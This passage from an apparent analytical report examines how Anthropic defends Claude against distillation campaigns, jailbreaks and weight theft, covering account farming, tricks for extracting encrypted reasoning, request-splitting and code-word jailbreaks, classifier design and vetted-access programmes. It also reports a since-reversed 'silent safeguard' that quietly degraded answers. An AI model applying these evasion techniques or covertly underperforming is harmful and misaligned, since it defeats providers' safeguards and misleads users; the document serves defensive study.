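| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning, and answers to pass on to its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | The same |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, grading of answers, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading of answers |
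| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a resale service, apparently to collect exchanges |

The figures for Alibaba in June and September overlap in time, so they can't be added together.

These counts all come from Anthropic. It attributed the February campaigns to three companies using IP addresses, payment patterns and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

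### How little each account did

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts and the days shows why a limit per account would have caught so little.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
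| Zhipu, cleaning up stolen reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |

In the April-to-June campaign, the average account sent about 1,150 requests in six weeks, or 26 a day. A programmer who uses Claude for work can easily send more. OWASP's example limit of one request a minute allows 1,440 a day, so the average Alibaba account would have stayed within it even on the busiest day. Some accounts must have been busier than others, but the copier could have spread the requests evenly.

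If Anthropic had set a much harsher limit of 20 requests a day, the same campaign would have needed 32,000 accounts instead of 25,000. At the Cambridge researchers' average American price of $0.26 for passing a text-message check, verifying the extra 7,000 accounts would have cost about $1,800. The limit would also have made Claude useless to most of the programmers who pay for it.

Alibaba probably didn't need so many accounts for speed. The April-to-June campaign averaged 444 requests a minute. Even if each answer were 10,000 tokens long, 45 customers could have generated all the output under Claude Fable 5.2's current limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute each.

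Having thousands of accounts also helped because new customers start with low limits, a small account attracts less attention than a huge one, and losing a small account to a ban does little damage. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### Where the accounts come from

Most of the copiers reached Claude through "transfer stations", services that hold large numbers of accounts and pass on requests from people in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Anthropic found that one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

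Uren describes the trade around them, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, and others provide foreign phone numbers or payment services. If Anthropic asks for identification, a supplier can forge it. If that fails, agents travel to poorer countries and recruit people to pass the check in person. Customers pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price. The transfer stations can charge so little partly because they use free credits for new accounts, share one subscription among several people, and sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies.

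Most of those customers are students, programmers and hobbyists who just want to use Claude. That makes the trade hard to shut down, because it would continue even if every AI company stopped copying Claude.

Some of the copied exchanges began with requests from ordinary users rather than from a copier. SenseTime bought records from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. These requests looked like real work because they were, much like the Google searches that Bing allegedly learned from.

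An owner can still find patterns by comparing accounts. For example, Anthropic says a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless by itself but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also looks for shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and tries to trace a group of accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. This monitoring works better against coordinated campaigns than against purchased conversations, which come from unrelated people.

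### Restricting access to the reasoning

In October Anthropic described three newer defences. The first protects the reasoning that Claude writes while working out an answer. Copiers value this reasoning more than the answer itself because it also shows how to find the answer. For a programming problem, for example, it shows what to check and when to give up on an idea.

Other companies also hide this text. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning for fear of distillation. The newsletter also mentions that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning that OpenAI had hidden.

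Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and keeps the original encrypted. But Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so a developer's program receives the encrypted text and sends it back with the next request. Copiers found that they could get Claude to write out the original by altering the conversation around the encrypted text. Moonshot and DeepSeek did this by moving the encrypted text into new conversations.

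Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes changes that close that route. Claude's servers now check that the encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If it doesn't, they reject the request or ignore the reasoning. The check applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and to every account on the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several models, the reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so a copier whose account is banned can no longer reuse its encrypted reasoning in an unlinked account. Older models can't read the newer models' reasoning either, so a copier can't take it to a model with weaker safeguards.

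Unlike a rate limit, this check applies to each request separately, so it works equally well whether the copier has ten accounts or 25,000.

Anthropic tested how much the reasoning matters by training models on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The test has 500 problems, so hiding the reasoning meant the copy solved 43 fewer, but it still solved 359. How many of those it solved because of training on Claude's outputs depends on how well it did before that training.

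Summaries therefore make copying less rewarding but don't prevent it. A copier might make up part of the difference by collecting more summaries, which the test doesn't measure.

### Blocking and charging for repeated attempts

The second defence is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract the reasoning. In designs like this, a lightweight check usually examines everything and a more careful one examines whatever the first flags, which reduces both computing and false positives. Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1%. The classifier has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language, which had worked before, and requests to write it out between special labels, which is how Alibaba collected its data.

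The third defence penalises failed attempts. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards whose false positive rate is below 0.1%. Debenedetti and colleagues' cost formula for content filters is based on the same idea, that an attacker who pays for each flagged query can't search as freely.

Anthropic reports that one company searched for ways to get at Claude's reasoning by sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. If a blocked request cost five cents, all 12,000 would cost $600. That is negligible for a large company, so the tighter limits and the bans probably matter more than the charges.

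Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. Quick bans make rate limits more useful, because a limited account could otherwise continue for weeks. An account limited to one request a minute and banned after two hours can send only 120 requests, so 28.8 million exchanges would take 240,000 accounts instead of 25,000. At $0.26 each, their phone checks alone would cost over $62,000. The limit also makes the bans more useful, because without it an account might send thousands of requests before Anthropic noticed it.

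### A fall of 90 to 99%

Early evidence suggests that the new methods have reduced the data that copiers harvest by about 90 to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The Reuters story *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes the company's more precise claim that the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before.

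The fall is therefore in stolen reasoning. Copiers may still be collecting ordinary answers and summaries, which were enough to reach 71.8% in Anthropic's test. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so its figure would overstate the success if some copiers have switched to a method it doesn't recognise or now buy more of their data from resellers.

Even a 99% fall in exchanges can leave a lot of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by 90% to 99%, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain. The three February campaigns together took 16 million, and Anthropic says its research found large gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A tenfold reduction may therefore delay a determined copier more than it weakens the copy, while a hundredfold reduction would be much harder to make up for.

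The copier can also switch to another target. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's top public model. It gave up because Fable's safeguards hindered it, and turned to another American company's best model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which Zhipu's employees thought less well protected. Anthropic wants other AI companies and cloud services to adopt similar defences, because otherwise its own defences may only divert copiers to them.

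### What the defences cost

Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by refusing copiers' requests, which amounted to trillions of tokens, but it doesn't say how much. At an average price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Anthropic would never have collected some of that money, though, because the copiers also used stolen cards and free credits.

Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, insert reminders, or change the available tools halfway through a task. On the affected models, these edits now make a request fail if they come before the encrypted reasoning in the conversation. Anthropic offers features that do the same jobs, but developers have to build them into their programs. Developers can instead use a setting that drops the reasoning and lets the request through. Anthropic recommends this only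 as a stopgap, because Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and can use significantly more output tokens, which the developer pays for.

There are smaller nuisances as well. According to the developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, someone who removes a password or personal data from a stored conversation must also remove all the reasoning that came after it. Switching accounts mid-session may make the next response slower and more expensive. People who use only Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything. Leaving conversations unedited also lets the servers reuse earlier computation, which saves developers some money.

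Anthropic limited the disruption by starting with new accounts, where it sees the most abuse. Existing customers had more than two months before Fable 5.2 extended the check to everybody. The delay must have helped copiers who held older accounts.

The classifier wrongly blocks some requests from honest customers, who also pay for those requests. Even a 0.1% error rate can matter, because agents send many requests. If the rate applies to each request and the mistakes are independent, a task with 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, the mistakes are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. Most customers would then never see one, but someone who studies how models reason, for example, might see many.

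### Altered answers for suspected copiers

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun have been copying versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's disclosures don't include StepFun, but they do include Xiaomi and SenseTime, which aren't in the advisory.

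The advisory describes copiers who spread their requests over several AI companies, cloud services and resellers, so that no single company sees the whole campaign. If one route is blocked, the copiers' software automatically switches to another. Companies therefore have good reason to share what they know about suspicious accounts, as Anthropic says it does.

The agencies also recommend giving suspected copiers altered answers. A banned copier knows to open another account, but one who doesn't notice the altered answers may keep paying for them and train a worse model. However, some suspects are honest customers, who may unknowingly put faulty code into a product or rely on a bad analysis. If they were blocked instead, they would know something was wrong and could complain.

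The share of altered answers that would go to honest customers depends on how much of the traffic comes from copiers. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of copiers' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. If copiers send 1% of all requests, about a tenth of the altered answers go to honest customers. If other defences then cut the copiers' share of requests to 0.1%, more than half of the altered answers go to honest customers. Altered answers therefore become harder to justify as the other defences succeed.

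Copiers may also be better than ordinary customers at spotting countermeasures. The agencies say copiers already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect them, and few customers test answers so thoroughly.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticizes Anthropic for a similar practice, in which Fable withholds some of its ability to help develop advanced AI models without telling the user. It argues that the classifier will inevitably affect some legitimate research. By contrast, Fable openly hands suspected distillation requests to an Opus model. An owner who wants to use altered answers could reduce the harm by reserving them for accounts that several independent signals link to a known campaign, and by openly blocking less certain cases.

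### How much the copies owe to Claude

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' AI strategy and say it makes developing a leading model significantly faster and cheaper. In February, Anthropic said these companies' progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. But Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

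After the February disclosure, Interconnects estimated that the three companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which it considered a substantial amount but hard to turn into a better model. The estimate implies about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have given it at most four billion tokens, or about 1% of the total, which is weak evidence that it depended on Claude.

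The later campaigns were much larger. Assuming the same length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly ten times the February estimate for all three companies combined. DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign disclosed in February. These figures are a reason to reconsider scepticism based on the February ones, but they don't prove that the companies benefited much. Companies may collect far more than they use, and in some of these exchanges Claude was answering customers, grading, or helping engineers with their own research.

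Anthropic's test with SWE-bench Verified is more direct evidence, because it measures what training on the data does to a model. But the test covers only one skill, and Anthropic chose the model it trained. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a leading Chinese model, one with Claude's outputs and one without, and compare them on many tasks. The companies that could do this have no reason to publish the result.

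Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It competes with the accused companies and has made political requests alongside its disclosures. In the February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips, because copying at scale also takes chips and because people unaware of the distillation would see the Chinese companies' progress as proof that the limits don't work. In the June letter, it asked lawmakers to "penalize bad behavior" and pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. According to Sokhansanj, Anthropic also published a policy paper during President Trump's visit to China in May that stressed distillation.

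None of this makes the counts wrong, and the three agencies back the general accusation, though they may have relied partly on information from Anthropic. The same concerns are a better reason to doubt the claims about consequences, such as the letter's statement that copying turns "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. A copier gets some of the abilities that money paid for, but still has to build data centres and train its own models.

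*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls companies' own defences necessary but insufficient and argues for targeted government action. Uren expects little from government action. In his view, sellers of access would adapt to anything short of a complete ban, and the US government has already held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

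### Whether copying is worth the effort

At least six large companies have put months of work into copying parts of Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to it. The companies evidently expected to gain more than they spent. Raff and colleagues had thought that stealing a model is rarely worth the effort, and that someone who wants a full copy of a translation service might as well build one.

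Price is part of the reason, because companies that train leading models can afford these campaigns. At $10 per million tokens, the February harvest would have cost between $1.5 million and $4 million by Interconnects' estimate, and gray-market discounts could reduce that to between $150,000 and $1.2 million. Alibaba's much larger campaign would have cost between $14 million and $38 million before any discount.

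These companies built their own models and also copied Claude. This breaks another assumption made by Raff and colleagues, that an attacker chooses between copying a model and building one. The companies already had models, chips and engineers, and used Claude to produce material that was expensive to make themselves, such as worked examples of long programming tasks. They didn't need a complete copy, because reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Even a partial copy of a chatbot can therefore be useful for many things, whereas a partial copy of a translator is useful only for the languages it covers.

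Raff and colleagues' view may still be right for the average company they were advising. A retailer's model for predicting demand is of little use to anyone else, and few competitors would open thousands of accounts to get it. Raff and colleagues also rated model stealing as "solvable" with other controls when the thief has only black-box access. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since measures around the model seem to have removed most of the stolen reasoning without making Claude harder to learn from. But Anthropic needed several defences at once, and introduced them after Alibaba had collected its 151 million exchanges.

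## Screening classifiers and vetted access for Claude

Before Anthropic used a classifier against distillation, it built screening classifiers to stop jailbreaks, mainly those that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These classifiers run on the same servers as Claude, so an attacker who has prepared a jailbreak on an open model still has to get it past them, and Anthropic can count the attempts that fail. Because all access goes through Anthropic, the company can also relax the checks for people it has vetted.

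### How Anthropic trains the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's screening classifiers. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not help with. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise disguised forbidden content. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

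Engineers use these examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the request before Claude answers. After every token Claude writes, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the server cuts the answer off. Users don't have to wait for a check of the whole answer, but they may see the harmless beginning of a blocked one.

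Anthropic set the threshold in an early prototype so strictly that the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours in total attacking this prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. Nobody found one that answered all ten test questions, even at half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused too many requests to be sold as a commercial chatbot.

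The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone trying to build a weapon would still be far from succeeding, because the work takes many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. The argument is weaker for someone who can fill the gaps from textbooks or other chatbots.

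The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless requests. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased computation by 23.7%. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a bounty programme later found one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic patched. The finder received $25,000.

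### Checking both sides of the exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in the first version of the classifiers. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get Claude to answer in code words, which a classifier that checked only the answer could not interpret.

Such tricks also make Claude less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, one trick lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. An attacker who can't check the answers would be left with many wrong ones. But one trick did much less damage than the other, so attackers may find others that do even less.

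Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate.

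The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the old pair because a larger model now had to check the answers. The increase applies only to the classifiers' share of the computing. If the old pair had added 24% to the computing needed to run Claude, the new classifier would add 36%.

Anthropic reduced this with the kind of two-stage design that it later used against distillation. A classifier about a third of the size checks every exchange and passes roughly 10% of them to the larger classifier. If the larger one costs 1 unit per exchange, the two together cost

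1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier can have a low threshold for flagging, because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing but doesn't block the user. The safeguard's total computing fell by a factor of 5.4. A more efficient version of the larger classifier accounted for a factor of three, so the two-stage design contributed a factor of less than two.

The small classifier now accounted for 77% of the remaining computing, so Anthropic replaced it with a probe. The probe multiplies the internal numbers Claude produces while writing by learned weights and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final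 decision combines both scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they are harder to fool together. A company that rents Claude can't build such a probe because it can't see the internal numbers.

### The 2025 and 2026 versions compared

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Testing by people | Over 3,000 hours, on the strict prototype | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts |
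| Successful attacks | 4.4% of automated attacks; one universal jailbreak in a bounty programme | One high-risk vulnerability, none universal |

Some of these improvements are smaller than they look. The 1% figure in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is relative to Claude Opus 4, which costs more to run than the model protected in 2025, so even an unchanged classifier would be a smaller share of the total. Most of the saving is still real, since the new system used 3.5% as much computing as the old pair of classifiers in a direct comparison.

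The refusal rates have a similar problem. The old pair of classifiers in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so 0.05% is a reduction of about a third. The exchange classifier on its own refused even less, 0.038%.

There were too few successful attacks to prove much. At the old pair's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers found eight in 993,000 attempts against the three newer designs combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old pair. This is better evidence that checking both sides of the exchange helps, although Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

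Paid testers may also miss jailbreaks that others find. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, with automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute has published an automated method that can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*.

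When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* reports. That same month, a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls on the model. Anthropic restored access in July with a new classifier that blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

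### When counting attempts helps

If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of success within 69 tries. But the classifier flags the failures, and TIME reports that Anthropic removes users who consistently try to jailbreak Claude. If Anthropic banned an account after ten flagged attempts, 69 tries would use up about seven accounts.

Finding a new jailbreak takes many more attempts. Testers of the 2026 version made about 114 attempts an hour and took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability, which would be about 3,400 attempts at that pace. If the classifier flagged nearly all of them, an attacker would go through about 340 accounts. An attacker who already has a jailbreak that works on the first try adds nothing to the count of flagged attempts.

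At the US price the Cambridge researchers reported, passing phone checks for 340 accounts would cost an attacker only about $90, so bans need to be combined with a more expensive barrier, such as an identity check.

The rule must also avoid banning honest users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a day gets a false flag every two days and reaches ten in about three weeks. Counting only the flags from a single day would protect that user, but not a toxicologist whose work triggers the classifier 5% of the time, because 200 requests would produce ten flags. A person should therefore review the flagged requests before the company bans anyone.

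How much a cap on attempts helps depends on how quickly success grows with repetition. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, measured this by sampling many answers to the same prompt. For large k, the share of requests on which all k attempts fail is approximately

F(k) = C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

C, ν and μ depend on the model and the attack. When the attack is weak, μ is zero and failures decline slowly, but when it is strong, μ is positive and failures soon disappear.

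This happens because, as with transferred attacks, some requests are much harder than others. If a single answer to a request is safe with probability p, all k answers are safe with probability p^k. After many attempts, mostly hard requests remain. A weak attack leaves some requests with p very close to 1, and repeating those achieves almost nothing. A strong attack occasionally gets an unsafe answer to even the hardest request, so repetition eventually succeeds on all of them.

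The table uses invented values, with C at 0.95, ν at 0.1, and μ at 0.02 for the strong attack.

| Attempts allowed per request | Success of a weak attack | Success of a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 38% |
| 100 | 40% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 52% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 62% | Almost 100% |

Lowering the cap from 1,000 attempts to 100 does little against the strong attack, but lowering it from 100 to ten cuts the attack's success rate from 92% to 38%. Ordinary conversations can exceed ten messages, but a cap of ten on messages the classifier flags is realistic because most honest users rarely send one.

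Against the weak attack, even a strict cap prevents fewer successes, but the attacker also gains little by continuing. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises the chance of success by only 12 percentage points, and the attacker loses many more accounts if the classifier flags every failure.

Halder and colleagues found the slow pattern in GPT-Turbo-4.5 under attack and the fast one in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They repeated fixed prompts, but someone who changes the attack after each failure could progress faster. Their results help explain why a low cap can matter, but Anthropic can't use them to determine what the cap should be.

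### One model with two sets of safeguards

A classifier often can't tell a company testing its own network from a criminal attacking it, because both may send exactly the same request. The provider therefore needs to know who is asking and whether they have permission.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

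The two models' scores differ on tests where the safeguards interfere. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, where the previous versions scored 60.9% and 55.8%. These are average losses, and someone who works mainly in a blocked area loses much more.

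Life scientists can apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and security professionals through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on a company's own systems, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
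| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier includes Mythos and lifts some restrictions on certain Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic still prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction.

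### What vetting costs

An individual applicant needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. A red team, a group that tests defences by attacking them, must provide more evidence, such as professional certifications or a redacted report of an earlier test. Its organisation must run background checks and restrict which devices and networks the team uses. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year.

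Anthropic asks for these security measures because an attacker who can't pass the vetting may try to steal access from someone who passed. A key that expires after seven days is useful to a thief for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, even the Defense tier will require login methods that resist phishing and will ban long-lived keys.

Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate approval for each service. Members also normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, which can be a problem for firms that have promised clients confidentiality. For Mythos, the standard period is 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says the data is kept partly to catch new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests, which a classifier may miss if it checks each exchange separately. Anthropic plans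 to let eligible businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage.

The provider pays for staff to check applications and review flagged requests, and loses customers it can't approve. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing applicants, including a main business outside defence, an identity that can't be verified, and location in a country whose government could compel access. Anthropic is also cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

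These decisions also give a few companies considerable influence over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A small firm that isn't approved has to compete without those tools against firms that have them.

Anthropic can avoid some of this vetting by selling the model's results without giving customers access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit, so this is much safer than direct access. But a list of flaws is useful to anyone who has stolen the code, and a fixed product can't help a researcher with unusual questions.

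### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Claude Mythos vs GPT-5.5-Cyber* describes two levels of access as of spring 2026. Most defenders would use GPT-5.5 with extra permissions for tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. Authorised attackers would use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model. Both levels required identity checks and a statement from the applicant's organisation, and OpenAI still blocked some uses, such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

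OpenAI had a separate model for offensive testing, whereas Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on the same models and has a third tier for critical infrastructure. OpenAI tightened login security before Anthropic did. Since 1 September, individual members of its programme have needed a passkey stored in hardware, according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* by Yubico, which sells such hardware. The two programmes may feel much the same to an applicant. Liu, who joined OpenAI's and then applied to Anthropic's, calls them similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

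### Complaints from researchers

At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Silicon Canals complained that a model advertised for science could not explain what a prion is without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, admitted that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

Anthropic answered that it had blocked biology broadly on purpose. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that useful and dangerous biology can look the same. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by studying toxic parts of snake venom. Building a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, which would have delayed Fable for users outside biology too. Since misuse could be catastrophic, Anthropic preferred to start with too many false positives and reduce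 them later.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced the biology downgrades by about 85%. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Professional researchers gained little because Fable still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model. Anthropic had said in June that approved biologists could use Mythos instead, but in August it had enrolled only the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. The complaint was therefore largely justified during those months.

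Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards became less disruptive for security researchers in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from them. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let Fable look for vulnerabilities, though penetration testing and exploit writing still went to an Opus model.

The silent safeguard against helping to develop advanced AI models drew a different complaint. Anthropic estimated that it would affect only 0.03% of traffic, but researchers could not tell whether a poor answer was deliberate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives a security argument for keeping the safeguard silent. Automated attacks improve by using feedback on which attempts the classifier flagged, and a slightly worse answer reveals much less than an error message. But Anthropic also lost the reports of false positives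 that had helped it improve its classifiers.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of the launch. Fable now tells users when it hands such a request to an Opus model. According to a comment on the same post, the visible version initially produced many more false positives. Fable handed over the commenter's request to check the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The commenter thought the answer was good and would not have noticed the switch without the message.

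## Model weights that are stolen or published

Anthropic's screening and vetting apply only to people who use Claude through the company. Someone who has a model's weights can run the model on their own computers instead.

| Control | Effect on someone who has the weights |
|---|---|
| Rate limits, bans, vetting | None, because they don't need an account |
| Hidden scores or reasoning | None, because they can read every number the model computes |
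| Screening classifier | None, unless they choose to run one |
| Monitoring of use | None |
| Withdrawal or regular retraining | None on the copy they already have |
| Adversarial training | Still makes the model harder to fool, but they can search offline for weak spots |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Works until they train it away |
| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model | Works until they supply the knowledge |

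A model's owner can't undo the theft or publication of its weights. In February 2023, Meta began sharing its language model LLaMA with researchers who applied for access. By early March the weights were circulating online, so vetting applicants no longer kept anyone out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, counts one or arguably two irreversible leaks of a leading model. It cites LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

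If thieves keep stolen weights to themselves, the owner's controls still work on everyone else. But the thieves can use their exact copy of the model to develop attacks on the owner's service. They also avoid the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. RAND estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

### How thieves could take the weights

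RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 attack routes in nine groups. Thieves might exploit a software flaw, steal a password, break into a building, tamper with a supplier's product or bribe an employee. The list also includes copying a model through its outputs, as in the campaigns against Claude. Attackers have used most of these routes against real organisations, and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

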